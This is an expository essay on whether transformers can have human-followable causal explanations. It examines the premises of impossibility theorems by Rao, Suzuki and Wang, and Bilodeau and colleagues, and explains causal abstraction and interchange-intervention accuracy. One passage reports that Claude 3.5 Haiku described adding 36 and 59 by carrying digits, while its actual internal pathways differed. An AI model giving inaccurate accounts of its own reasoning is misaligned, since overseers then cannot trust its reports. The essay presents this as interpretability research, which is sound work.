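# What an impossibility theorem for causal explanation of transformers would have to assume

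## Transformers, causal explanations and what an impossibility theorem says

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments and computes, through a stack of layers, a probability for each fragment that might come next. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. Their developers design the architecture and the training procedure, but not the resulting computation. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the network predicts well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers almost never understand the mechanisms this produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms.

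Some people think the field must fail in principle because a transformer's outputs can never have a causal explanation that a human could follow. That claim is much stronger than saying nobody has found one yet, and the natural way to establish it would be a theorem. Its premises would have to specify what counts as an explanation, how long an explanation may be, how much error it may contain, and which networks and inputs it has to cover. Some choices make the theorem trivially true and others make it plainly false, so most of the dispute is about the premises.

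### Inside a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of "camembert", which might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then changes that vector only by adding something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It does no processing itself, but whatever one layer passes on to a later layer goes through it. If $h_0$ is the starting vector, then after $\ell$ layers the stream holds

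$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where the two terms are the outputs of the two kinds of component in layer $k$. (This leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head uses the stream at each position to compute three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the second token's value the head adds to the stream of the first. In the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", information about Dallas has to reach the word "is", where the network computes the next word, and only attention heads can move it there.

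A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, associates MLPs with transforming information and retrieving facts. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

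Anyone who has a transformer's weights can run every step of its computation and record every intermediate number, called an activation. But there are very many activations, and a single one rarely means anything by itself.

### Interventions

Full access also allows an unusually clean kind of experiment, called an intervention. The researcher replaces an internal activation $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, leaves everything else intact, runs the rest of the computation, and compares the new output with the original. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this intervention as $do(h := \tilde{h})$.

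Observation alone gives weaker evidence of causation than intervention does. If you threw block letters into a pond, you might be able to decode the word from the ripples with good enough apparatus, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Millière and Buckner use this example to explain why decoding a fact from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. They take a test from the philosophy of science, under which X directly causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

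Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin. The researchers found groups of features (patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept) for Texas. They suppressed these and activated the features for California, which they had identified from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The output changed to "Sacramento". So an intermediate "which state" step does affect the answer, although the researchers also found a more direct path operating alongside it.

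### Post-hoc and causal explanations

A post-hoc explanation is constructed after an output and is not guaranteed to describe what caused it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes such explanations as produced by a separate mechanism with no formal connection to the original model. A causal explanation describes internal variables and their effects, and correctly predicts what happens when someone changes those variables.

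Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 has both a post-hoc explanation and a causal one. The model correctly answers 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This post-hoc explanation is wrong. They found two pathways running in parallel inside the network. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other determines that the sum ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95.

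This second account is causal and makes predictions that could be wrong. The same "6 plus 9" feature is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the correct year is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998, which ends in 8, as 9+9 does. No one would have expected this result from the explanation about carrying the 1.

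Post-hoc explanations need not be verbal, and they can track outputs very closely. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. This inference fails whether or not COMPAS depends on race because, as Rudin points out, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

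*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that simplified accounts can still give real understanding if their users keep track of where they depart from the model. That seems right for many purposes, but it does not help here because the disputed claim is about causes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish explanations that only produce the same outputs as the network from those whose intermediate steps also match the network's. An impossibility proof for the weaker standard would also apply to the stronger one, since a causal explanation must get the outputs right too, but an explanation that meets the weaker standard may still fail the stronger one.

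### Kolmogorov complexity

A theorem about short explanations needs a measure of length that does not depend on anyone's writing style. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes an object or function. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to define the explanations of at most $k$ bits, and notes that there are at most $2^{k+1}-1$ of them, because there are no more programs than that. However, no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, and it does not measure clarity. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi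 observe, compressing a file does not obviously make it easier to understand.

### The template

An impossibility theorem for transformers would have roughly this form:

> For every (or some, or most) transformer in class C, no explanation of size at most k, linked to the network by mappings in M, has error at most ε on the inputs and interventions in D.

Take as a candidate explanation "find the state the city is in, then find that state's capital".

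- C is the class of networks. It could contain every transformer anyone could write down, or only those that training on ordinary text tends to produce.
- k is the size bound, the largest explanation that counts as comprehensible, in bits, nodes of a diagram or hours of reading. The candidate is longer than it looks, because it has to include a table of cities and states.
- M is the set of permitted alignment maps. An alignment map specifies which part of the network's activations stands for which variable of the explanation; here it would link the variable "state" to the Texas and California features. (Causal abstraction is the formal theory of when such a link holds.)
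- ε is the error tolerance, for instance the share of state swaps after which the network may output something other than the predicted capital. It can apply to the average case or to the worst one.
- D is the set of inputs and interventions on which the explanation has to work. It might be fifty prompts about capitals or everything anyone could type. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard when they define understanding partly as the ability to predict a network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs".

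Raising k, widening M or loosening ε allows more explanations, which makes the theorem harder to prove. Enlarging D makes it easier, at least if ε limits the worst-case error, because the explanation must then be accurate on more inputs. So anyone can prove some impossibility theorem by choosing a tiny k and requiring zero error on all inputs. Such a theorem would be of little interest unless those choices matched what people mean by an explanation a human could follow.

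### The weights are already an exact explanation

Every transformer is a perfect causal explanation of itself. Its weights and architecture, with every activation mapped to itself, predict the effect of every intervention on every input without error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the record of the network's computation on a single input the "straightforward explanation", which amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. They add that it is neither concise nor illuminating. Millière and Buckner likewise regard a complete mathematical description of a language model as useless for explaining what it does in a particular context.

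The trivial explanation satisfies the template, whether or not it is useful. The largest version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, or about 1.1 trillion bits at 16 bits each. If k is comfortably above that and M allows the trivial map, the theorem is false for this network whatever D and ε are. An impossibility result therefore needs a smaller k or a restriction on the explanation's form, such as requiring every variable to correspond to a concept people have a word for.

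Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. Such an explanation would compute the same function, but it could be much shorter. Two programs can compute the same function even if one is a thousand times longer, and a trained network might be the longer one. Rao shows that an exact account of the outputs must be at least as long as the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) derives a similar lower bound for systems whose outputs are random. The weights give only an upper bound on the length needed. An exact causal account may have to be longer than the lower bound, because it must also match the internal steps.

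### Every, some or most

A single counterexample would disprove the claim that no transformer has a small causal explanation, and there are good candidates. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) using a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) calls a transformer for ordinary addition "known-good" only if researchers have identified and tested every edge case, such as 55555+44445, where a carry runs through all the digits, and the network makes at most one mistake in a million.

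A defender of the claim will probably answer that it was never about toy networks, and restrict C to large ones. That restriction is reasonable but insufficient, because padding the explained toy network with a billion parameters that have no effect produces a large transformer that still has a small explanation. The defender has to name some other property that real language models have and padded toys lack, and then use that property in the proof.

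The claim "some transformer has no small explanation" is at the other extreme. Refuting it would require showing that every network in C has a small explanation, and it is easy to prove if explanations must be exact. There are only $2^{k+1}-1$ possible explanations of k bits or fewer, and each can be exact for only one function. If the networks in C compute more functions than that, at least one network has no exact explanation of that size. That network might just store a table of random digits, so the proof gives no information about Claude.

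A sceptic about real systems needs to prove that most trained transformers have no small explanation, which is the hardest version of the claim to prove. "Most" requires a probability distribution over training runs, and the relevant evidence is a sample of trained networks, so a single network can neither refute nor establish the claim. A counting argument is not enough either, because most functions are incompressible if every function counts equally, but training does not pick functions that way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks generalise by picking up regularities in their data, and that regularity is the same thing as compressibility. This is a reason to expect some compression in trained networks, but it does not guarantee that the compressed version is small.

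D needs the same care. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating it. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *a geometric calculator* that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 and converting 14 back to February. Both results count against a theorem whose D contains only such sums, but a theorem about everything the models do could still hold.

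### Existence, finding and grasping

People who say that transformers are inexplicable may mean that no small explanation exists, that one exists but no feasible computation would find it, or that someone could find one but people could not check or grasp it. If no small explanation exists, nobody will find or grasp one, but proving that nobody can find or grasp one would not prove that none exists.

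The template as written is about whether a causal explanation exists. If it holds for a given network, more computing power, a cleverer method or an AI assistant would not help find one.

A theorem about finding an explanation would need an extra premise limiting the searcher's computation. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so no general procedure is sure to identify the shortest program, even though one always exists. But an explainer needs only a program that is short enough, and might get it from a lucky guess or from knowledge of how the network was trained.

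Most of the discouraging experimental evidence also concerns finding explanations. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. These results reflect the reach of their tools in 2025 and are weak evidence that no explanations exist for the other prompts. Barez and colleagues, writing in 2026, list incomplete explanations and poor scaling to large models among the field's limitations, and judge them "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". This is an opinion rather than a result, though no known theorem contradicts it.

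Grasping an explanation is different again, because it depends on people. An explanation could be short and correct but use concepts humans have no words for, a possibility that Barez and colleagues take seriously. Rao's definitions obscure this problem by treating k as a measure of human cognitive capacity, so that anything under k bits counts as interpretable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this principle is true. A theorem refuting it would need a premise about what people can learn, given time, teaching and tools, as well as premises about networks.

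## Three published limits on explanation and their premises

Some published theorems sound much like the sceptic's claim, and three are specific enough to compare with the template. Two require an explanation to reproduce a system's outputs exactly, and the third covers only explanations that give each input feature a score.

### Explanations shorter than the function they explain

Rao treats an AI system as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function $g$, with the same kinds of input and output, that approximates $f$ and has Kolmogorov complexity $K(g)$ of at most $k$. His complexity gap theorem states that if

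$$K(g) < K(f) - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then $f$ and $g$ give different outputs on at least one input.

The proof takes two lines. If $f$ and $g$ agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$. Then $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption. (The argument works without the constant.)

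This is true of every computable function, trained or not. For the same reason, any program shorter than the shortest correct sorting program must get some list wrong.

Rao's definition of an explanation is also very permissive. Since $g$ is only an input-output function, it has no internal variables that could correspond to an attention head or a "which state" step. A local explanation needs to work only near one input $x_0$, so even a constant can qualify. If the output of $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, then the constant $f(x_0)$ is within $\delta$ of the output of $f$ everywhere within a distance $\delta/L$ of $x_0$. So if $f(x_0) = 0.7$, "the output is 0.7" is a short and accurate local explanation, even though it has no causal content. Rao leaves causal and counterfactual notions of explanation to future work.

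The theorem still rules out exact causal explanations of the same length, since those must also get the outputs right. But it compares $k$ with $K(f)$, and nobody knows $K(f)$ for any language model. Rao offers a practical version that replaces Kolmogorov complexity with measures such as the number of weights. The proposition behind it shows only that a network's complexity is at most about that large, but his proof treats this upper limit as the actual value. The toy network padded with idle parameters is a counterexample.

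One disagreement is also not much of a failure. Imagine a chatbot that follows a few simple rules unless someone types a particular 100-character password, after which it recites a huge table of random digits. Its Kolmogorov complexity is enormous because of the table, yet an explanation that leaves out the table is correct for everyone who doesn't know the password. (Rao does prove a much larger error for functions chosen at random, which trained networks are not.)

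### The regulatory trilemma

Rao argues from this that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible explanation error all at once. Regulators would have to limit the complexity of AI systems, tolerate some error, or give up on explanations that people can follow. He suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may already contain a contradiction, because it requires systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output.

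His proof starts from the premise that $K(f)$ can be arbitrarily large if capabilities are unrestricted, and so can exceed any human limit. The gap theorem then guarantees some error. Next, Rao claims that this error stops being negligible as the gap between $K(f)$ and the human limit grows, and here the proof fails. He relies on the bound

$$\varepsilon_f(k) \ge \min_{x,\; y \ne f(x)} d(f(x), y),$$

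where $\varepsilon_f(k)$ is the smallest worst-case error that an explanation of at most $k$ bits can achieve and $d$ is the distance between two outputs. The right-hand side is the smallest amount by which any output could be wrong. It contains neither $k$ nor $K(f)$, so it cannot grow with the gap. If the outputs are yes or no, it always equals one full mistake, which might occur on a single input. If the outputs are probabilities, it can be as close to zero as you like.

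*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, by Atsushi Suzuki and Jing Wang, contains a construction that works as a counterexample, although they use it for a different purpose. The construction starts with a simple probability distribution over outputs and moves a tiny amount of probability $\delta$ onto one output that has no short description. Any program for the new distribution must be long, because someone could use it to recover the output whose probability went up. Yet the two distributions never differ by more than $\delta$. The complexity gap can therefore be arbitrarily large while the error is arbitrarily small, even in the worst case.

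Capability is also only weakly linked to complexity. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game would never finish in practice, but it has low Kolmogorov complexity because it is short and the measure ignores running time.

The argument supports only a more modest claim, that a system with $K(f) > k$ cannot comply with a regulation requiring explanations of at most $k$ bits with zero error. Rao recommends that regulators state how much error they will accept, with stricter limits for riskier uses. This is sensible and does not depend on the trilemma. As Rao quotes it, Article 13 requires "sufficient transparency", not zero error.

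### Explanation length and predictive performance

Unlike Rao, Suzuki and Wang take into account how well the system performs. They consider any computable system that assigns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$ to each output $y$ given an input $x$, which includes language models and image generators. Their "quadrilemma" is that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation, and complete faithfulness of the explanation to the system.

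The paper leaves interpretability undefined and assumes only that an interpretable explanation must be short. It proves that a short explanation is impossible when the other three conditions hold. A long but repetitive explanation also counts as short, because a short program could generate it.

Complete faithfulness is a strict condition. From the explanation $e_x$ for an input $x$, a fixed program must be able to compute the probability of every possible output to any number of decimal places. Performance is the log perplexity, $-\log Q(y \mid x)$, which is low when the system gave a high probability to the output that actually occurred. Complexity is $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ when given $x$. If $|e_x|$ is the explanation's length in bits, then on average over the environment, and leaving out constant and logarithmic terms,

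$$\mathbb{E}\,|e_X| + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log Q(Y \mid X)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\, C(Y \mid X).$$

The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. Suppose a receiver already has $x$, and a sender wants to transmit $y$.

1. The sender transmits the explanation $e_x$.
2. From this the receiver computes the probability of each possible output, and lays the probabilities end to end as segments of the interval from 0 to 1.
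3. The sender transmits a binary fraction that falls inside the segment for $y$. If the segment has length 1/1024, this takes about 10 bits, and in general it takes about $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ bits.
4. The receiver finds the segment that contains the fraction, and outputs $y$.

The explanation, the fraction and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces $y$ from $x$. By definition, no such program is shorter than $C(y \mid x)$, so the inequality follows. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

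So the explanation must be at least as long as the difference between the output's complexity and its log perplexity. Suppose the task is to predict 1,000 fair coin tosses. The sequence of tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but the best possible predictor also has a log perplexity of 1,000 bits. The bound is then roughly zero, as it should be, because "each toss is heads with probability one half" completely explains the predictor.

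The bound is large only if the system assigns high probability to outputs that have no short description. Suzuki and Wang give the example of an environment whose only possible output is an incompressible string. A system that always produces this string has a log perplexity of zero, so its explanation must be about as long as the string and in effect contain it.

Whether real language is like this is an open empirical question. Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of computing the complexity term in practice. They hypothesize that no short program generates text well, on the grounds that text generation was poor until large language models arrived. That history is stronger evidence that people failed to find such a program than that none exists.

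### Whether the bound can exceed one output

A more serious problem is that the inequality cannot force an explanation to be longer than a single output, apart from the constant and logarithmic terms. This is because log perplexity is never negative, and $C(y \mid x)$ is never much larger than the length of $y$, since a program can just print $y$.

Suppose a chatbot's reply is 1,000 words long. Suzuki and Wang cite an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for English nonfiction. At most, the theorem could require an explanation that takes about four minutes to read, which is hardly beyond human comprehension. (The ceiling is higher for image generators, where one output can run to millions of bits.)

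Suzuki and Wang observe that the quadrilemma also covers global explanations, which work for all inputs, because a global explanation must be at least as long as the explanation for any single input. This is correct but does not answer the objection, because a global explanation that must be at least as long as a four-minute text might be no longer than that.

The theorem can still be repaired. Because it applies to any computable system, we can treat a million prompts as a single input and the million replies as a single output. A global explanation of the chatbot also explains this batch version if we add a fixed instruction to apply it to each prompt in turn. The ceiling is now the combined length of a million replies. The explanation must be at least as long as the shortest program for all the replies together, minus the model's total log perplexity.

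This repaired bound could be very large if the model has memorised many unrelated facts, but it will be small if the model's confident replies follow from a few rules. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on how much information the model has stored. The bound also applies only to explanations of everything the model does, so someone could still explain the reply "Austin" in a paragraph.

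The coding argument depends less on complete faithfulness than Suzuki and Wang's presentation suggests. They leave approximate explanations to future work and advise researchers to explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application. But if an explanation assigns the actual output at least half the probability that the model does, the sender needs only about one extra bit.

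Suzuki and Wang also remark that their framework is not limited to black-box explanations, because the values of internal states can be appended to the output. This would raise the ceiling a lot, since a transformer computes far more activations than output tokens. But a completely faithful explanation would then have to reproduce every activation, whereas a causal explanation with three variables only has to get those three right. Appended activations also only record what happened. To cover what would happen if a researcher changed one of them, the theorem would have to include the intervention in the input. It would also need a new measure of performance, because the environment supplies correct answers to questions but no correct activations.

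### Scores for input features

Feature attribution methods are post-hoc methods that score each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a loan applicant's income, by its contribution to the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two popular examples. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that such scores can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves.

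Their main theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear, two properties that seem desirable. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and its output on a baseline, which may be a reference input or an average over many inputs. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of simpler functions, the model's scores are the sums of those functions' scores.

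Now suppose a loan applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would raise their credit score. Someone who answers from the attribution scores has a sensitivity (how reliably they say yes when the answer is yes) and a specificity (how reliably they say no when it is no). Anyone can achieve a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$ without looking at the model, by saying yes at random with probability $p$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case over a moderately rich class of models, no rule based on complete and linear scores does better:

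$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Two toy models with a single feature $x$ show why. Let the baseline be $x = 0$ and the applicant be at $x = 1$. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs 0 at the baseline, rises linearly to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls linearly to 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in both models. But a small increase in the applicant's $x$ raises model A's output and lowers model B's, and nobody can tell from the score which will happen. The general proof uses the same freedom. It changes a model's behaviour near the input and compensates elsewhere so that the scores stay the same.

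The gradient, the slope of the output at the applicant's own position, distinguishes the two models because it is 1 for model A and −2 for model B. Because the gradient is not complete, the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can succeed on questions where SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail, and that running the model repeatedly on altered inputs also works. They do not conclude that the goals of interpretability are impossible.

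Other results about attribution are similarly narrow. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the Lean proof language, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. Suppose two loan models are equally accurate, but one relies on salary and the other on tax paid. A faithful ranking has to put salary first for one model and tax first for the other, a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking has to order every pair of features, so it must place either salary or tax above the other. This is a problem for anyone who retrains a model and expects the same explanation. It does not arise for a causal explanation of a single network, because that explanation need not stay the same when the network changes.

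*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves a limit involving correlated features: scores for individual features fail even on extremely simple functions. But it gives a positive result for scores that apply to groups of features, so changing the form of the explanation was enough to avoid the limit.

The Bilodeau theorems do not support a general impossibility claim, mainly because they cover only explanations that assign scores to inputs. Every complete and linear method fails on Model B, yet the model is just two straight lines that anyone could explain in a sentence. The explanation "find the state, then find its capital" is also not a list of scores for the words in a prompt. Researchers test it by changing activations inside the network, and the theorems do not restrict what they can learn that way.

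### The three results in the template

| Part of the template | Rao | Suzuki and Wang | Bilodeau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier and class C | Every function with $K(f) > k + c$ | Every computable system that assigns probabilities to outputs | Some models in any moderately rich class |
| Size k | Any number of bits below $K(f) - c$ | Fewer bits, on average, than conditional complexity minus log perplexity | One score per input feature, however many digits it has |
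| Mappings M | None: only outputs have to match | None: only output probabilities have to match | None: the method must be complete and linear |
| Error ε | Zero | Zero, to any number of decimal places | Anything better than random guessing |
| Inputs and interventions D | All inputs, no internal interventions | All inputs, no internal interventions | Changes to the input being explained, no internal interventions |

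None of the theorems uses attention, layers, the residual stream or any other property of transformers. Rao's bound and the Suzuki–Wang bound also apply to explanations of a spreadsheet. The mappings row is empty because none of the results links a variable in the explanation to anything inside the network. A theorem about causal explanation would need a definition of such a link.

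## Causal abstraction and interchange-intervention accuracy

Causal abstraction is the most developed definition of such a link. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory and shows that many of the field's methods are special cases of it.

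### Algorithms as causal graphs

Suppose a network receives four numbers and has to evaluate $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes

$$L = (x_1 = x_2), \qquad R = (x_3 = x_4), \qquad Z = (L = R).$$

Formally, this is a deterministic causal model, which consists of a set of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that computes it from the others. Drawing an arrow from each variable to the ones whose rules depend on it gives a graph in which the inputs lead to $L$ and $R$, and $L$ and $R$ lead to the output $Z$.

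To intervene on $L$, you replace its rule with a fixed value and recompute everything downstream. In an interchange intervention, that value is the one $L$ would have on another input, called the source. The input being processed is called the base.

| | $L$ | $R$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3, 3, 5, 6) | True | False | False |
| Source (1, 2, 4, 4) | False | True | False |
| Base with the source's $L$ | False | False | True |

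Swapping in the source's left equality turns the answer from False to True. Both inputs give False on their own, so a network can't pass this trial by ignoring the swap or by copying the source's answer.

Other algorithms solve the same task. One computes $L$ and does the rest in one step, and another copies $x_1$ and does everything else in one step. They all give the same outputs on every input, so only interventions can distinguish them.

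### The abstraction map

To compare the algorithm with a network, we need a function $\tau$ that takes a complete set of activations and returns a value for every variable in the algorithm. We also need a function $\omega$ that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if

$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ in some chosen set, where $N_i$ is the state of the network after the intervention and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the algorithm after the translated one. So you can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm, and you end up in the same place. Mathematicians say that the two operations commute.

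Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this a τ-abstraction, and also require every state of the algorithm to correspond to some state of the network. They point out that $\tau$ may still be hopelessly tangled, with each variable depending on activations all over the network. A constructive abstraction rules this out by giving each variable its own neurons, which no other variable may use. (Some neurons can be left over.)

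Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to satisfy this definition on the equality task, with four neurons for $L$ and four for $R$. They used three shapes instead of numbers, so there were only 81 possible inputs, 6,561 ways to pair a base with one source, and 531,441 ways to pair it with separate sources for $L$ and $R$. The network and the algorithm agreed in every case.

Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Let $a$ be 1 if $L$ is True and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ do the same for $R$. Imagine a network that stores these in two neurons as

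$$p = a + b, \qquad q = a + 2b,$$

and outputs True when $3p = 2q$, which happens exactly when $a = b$. On the base above, $p = 1$ and $q = 1$. On the source, $p = 1$ and $q = 2$. If you swap $p$, or $q$, or both, the output stays False, although the algorithm predicts True. So no choice of these neurons stands for $L$.

But $p$ and $q$ together determine both variables, since $a = 2p - q$ and $b = q - p$. In the coordinates $(a, b)$, the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1). Replacing only the base's $a$ with the source's gives (0, 0), which converts back to $p = q = 0$, and the network correctly outputs True. This is a distributed abstraction because each variable has its own part of the activation space after an invertible change of coordinates, but not necessarily its own neurons.

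Nobody knows the right coordinates for a real network in advance, so the standard method, distributed alignment search, learns them. It keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and trains a rotation of the activations until swaps in the rotated space have the effects the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues report that this works for a network trained on the equality task, even though inspecting its weights does not reveal which algorithm it uses.

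### Counting successful swaps

Exact abstraction is all or nothing, and a single failed swap refutes it. Researchers therefore usually report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left\{N_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\right\}.$$

Here $D$ is a set of base–source pairs, and $N_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ when the part aligned with variable $V$ takes its value from source $s$. $A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. If 905 of 1,000 pairs match, the IIA is 0.905. In the template, ε is one minus the lowest IIA that counts as a pass. The formula compares only final outputs, so it is a weaker test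 than the condition on $\tau$, which covers every variable.

An IIA of 0.905 is hard to interpret. If each of the four numbers is drawn at random from 1 to 20, a pair matches one time in 20. Swapping $L$ changes the predicted answer only if the first pair matches in exactly one of the base and source inputs, which has probability $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$. The predicted answer therefore stays the same with probability 0.905. So if the network solves the task, even an absurd explanation that aligns $L$ with a dead neuron, one that has no effect on anything, has an IIA of about 0.905.

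A network that computes $L$ in the aligned place, but goes wrong at random in 95 of 1,000 trials, gets the same score. You can tell the two apart by counting only the trials in which the answer should change. On those trials, the dead neuron scores 0 and the noisy network about 0.9. Choosing the inputs so that half the swaps should change the answer would also help, since the dead neuron would then score 0.5. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on the equality task, the algorithm that copies $x_1$ scored around 50%, while a perfect explanation would score 100%.

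Balanced data does not remove the problem. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate formulas of the form "(A and B) or C", in which A, B and C were each true half the time. They aligned the final answer with a site partway through the network and got an IIA of about 0.78. The site turned out to track only C, and a site that holds only C should score about that high. If C is true in the source, the answer is True regardless of A and B. If C is false, the swap still succeeds whenever "A and B" has the same value in the base and the source, which happens 10 times in 16. The expected IIA is therefore 1/2 + (1/2 × 10/16) = 13/16, or about 0.81, so an explanation that misses half the formula can still score near 0.8.

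### Graded and alternative notions

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an analysis in which 70% of swaps succeed is mostly right or could be completely misleading. They address this by allowing different algorithms for different inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers and found that its early layers kept the numbers separate, its last layer held only the total, and the layers in between matched several partial sums imperfectly. They then assigned each input to whichever algorithm worked on it.

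Inputs that no algorithm fits are assigned to what they call the trivial model, which has one internal variable holding the whole answer. This model had perfect IIA at every layer but gives no insight into how the network adds. They therefore also report strength, the share of inputs explained by something other than the trivial model. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single algorithms explained at most half the inputs with perfect IIA, while combinations of algorithms explained 75% or 88%.

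This is an improvement, but the explanation now has to include the assignment of inputs to algorithms. Pîslar and colleagues find the assignment by a greedy search, and if no simple rule reproduces it, the explanation has to list it input by input. For 1,000 addition problems and two algorithms, the list could take up to 1,000 bits, far more than the algorithms themselves, and those bits should count towards $k$.

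Li and colleagues partly fix this by looking for a rule. They connect two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, look for large groups in which almost every pair is connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. In the formula task, the good group consisted mostly of inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer was just C. This suggested adding "A and B" as a variable, and repeating the procedure eventually recovered the whole algorithm. It also showed that the network was not using "(A or C) and (B or C)", which has the same truth table.

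They then tried a harder case, in which a prompt lists ten groups such as "John fills a cup with beer" and ends with a question about one of them. They hypothesized that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds the position of the right group and then fetches the answer from there. Swaps worked for only 24% of input pairs. Most of the successful cases involved questions about the first three groups or the last one, and a classifier based on that rule selected inputs with an IIA of 90%. A classifier based on the model's internal features reached 98%, but the position rule is much easier to understand.

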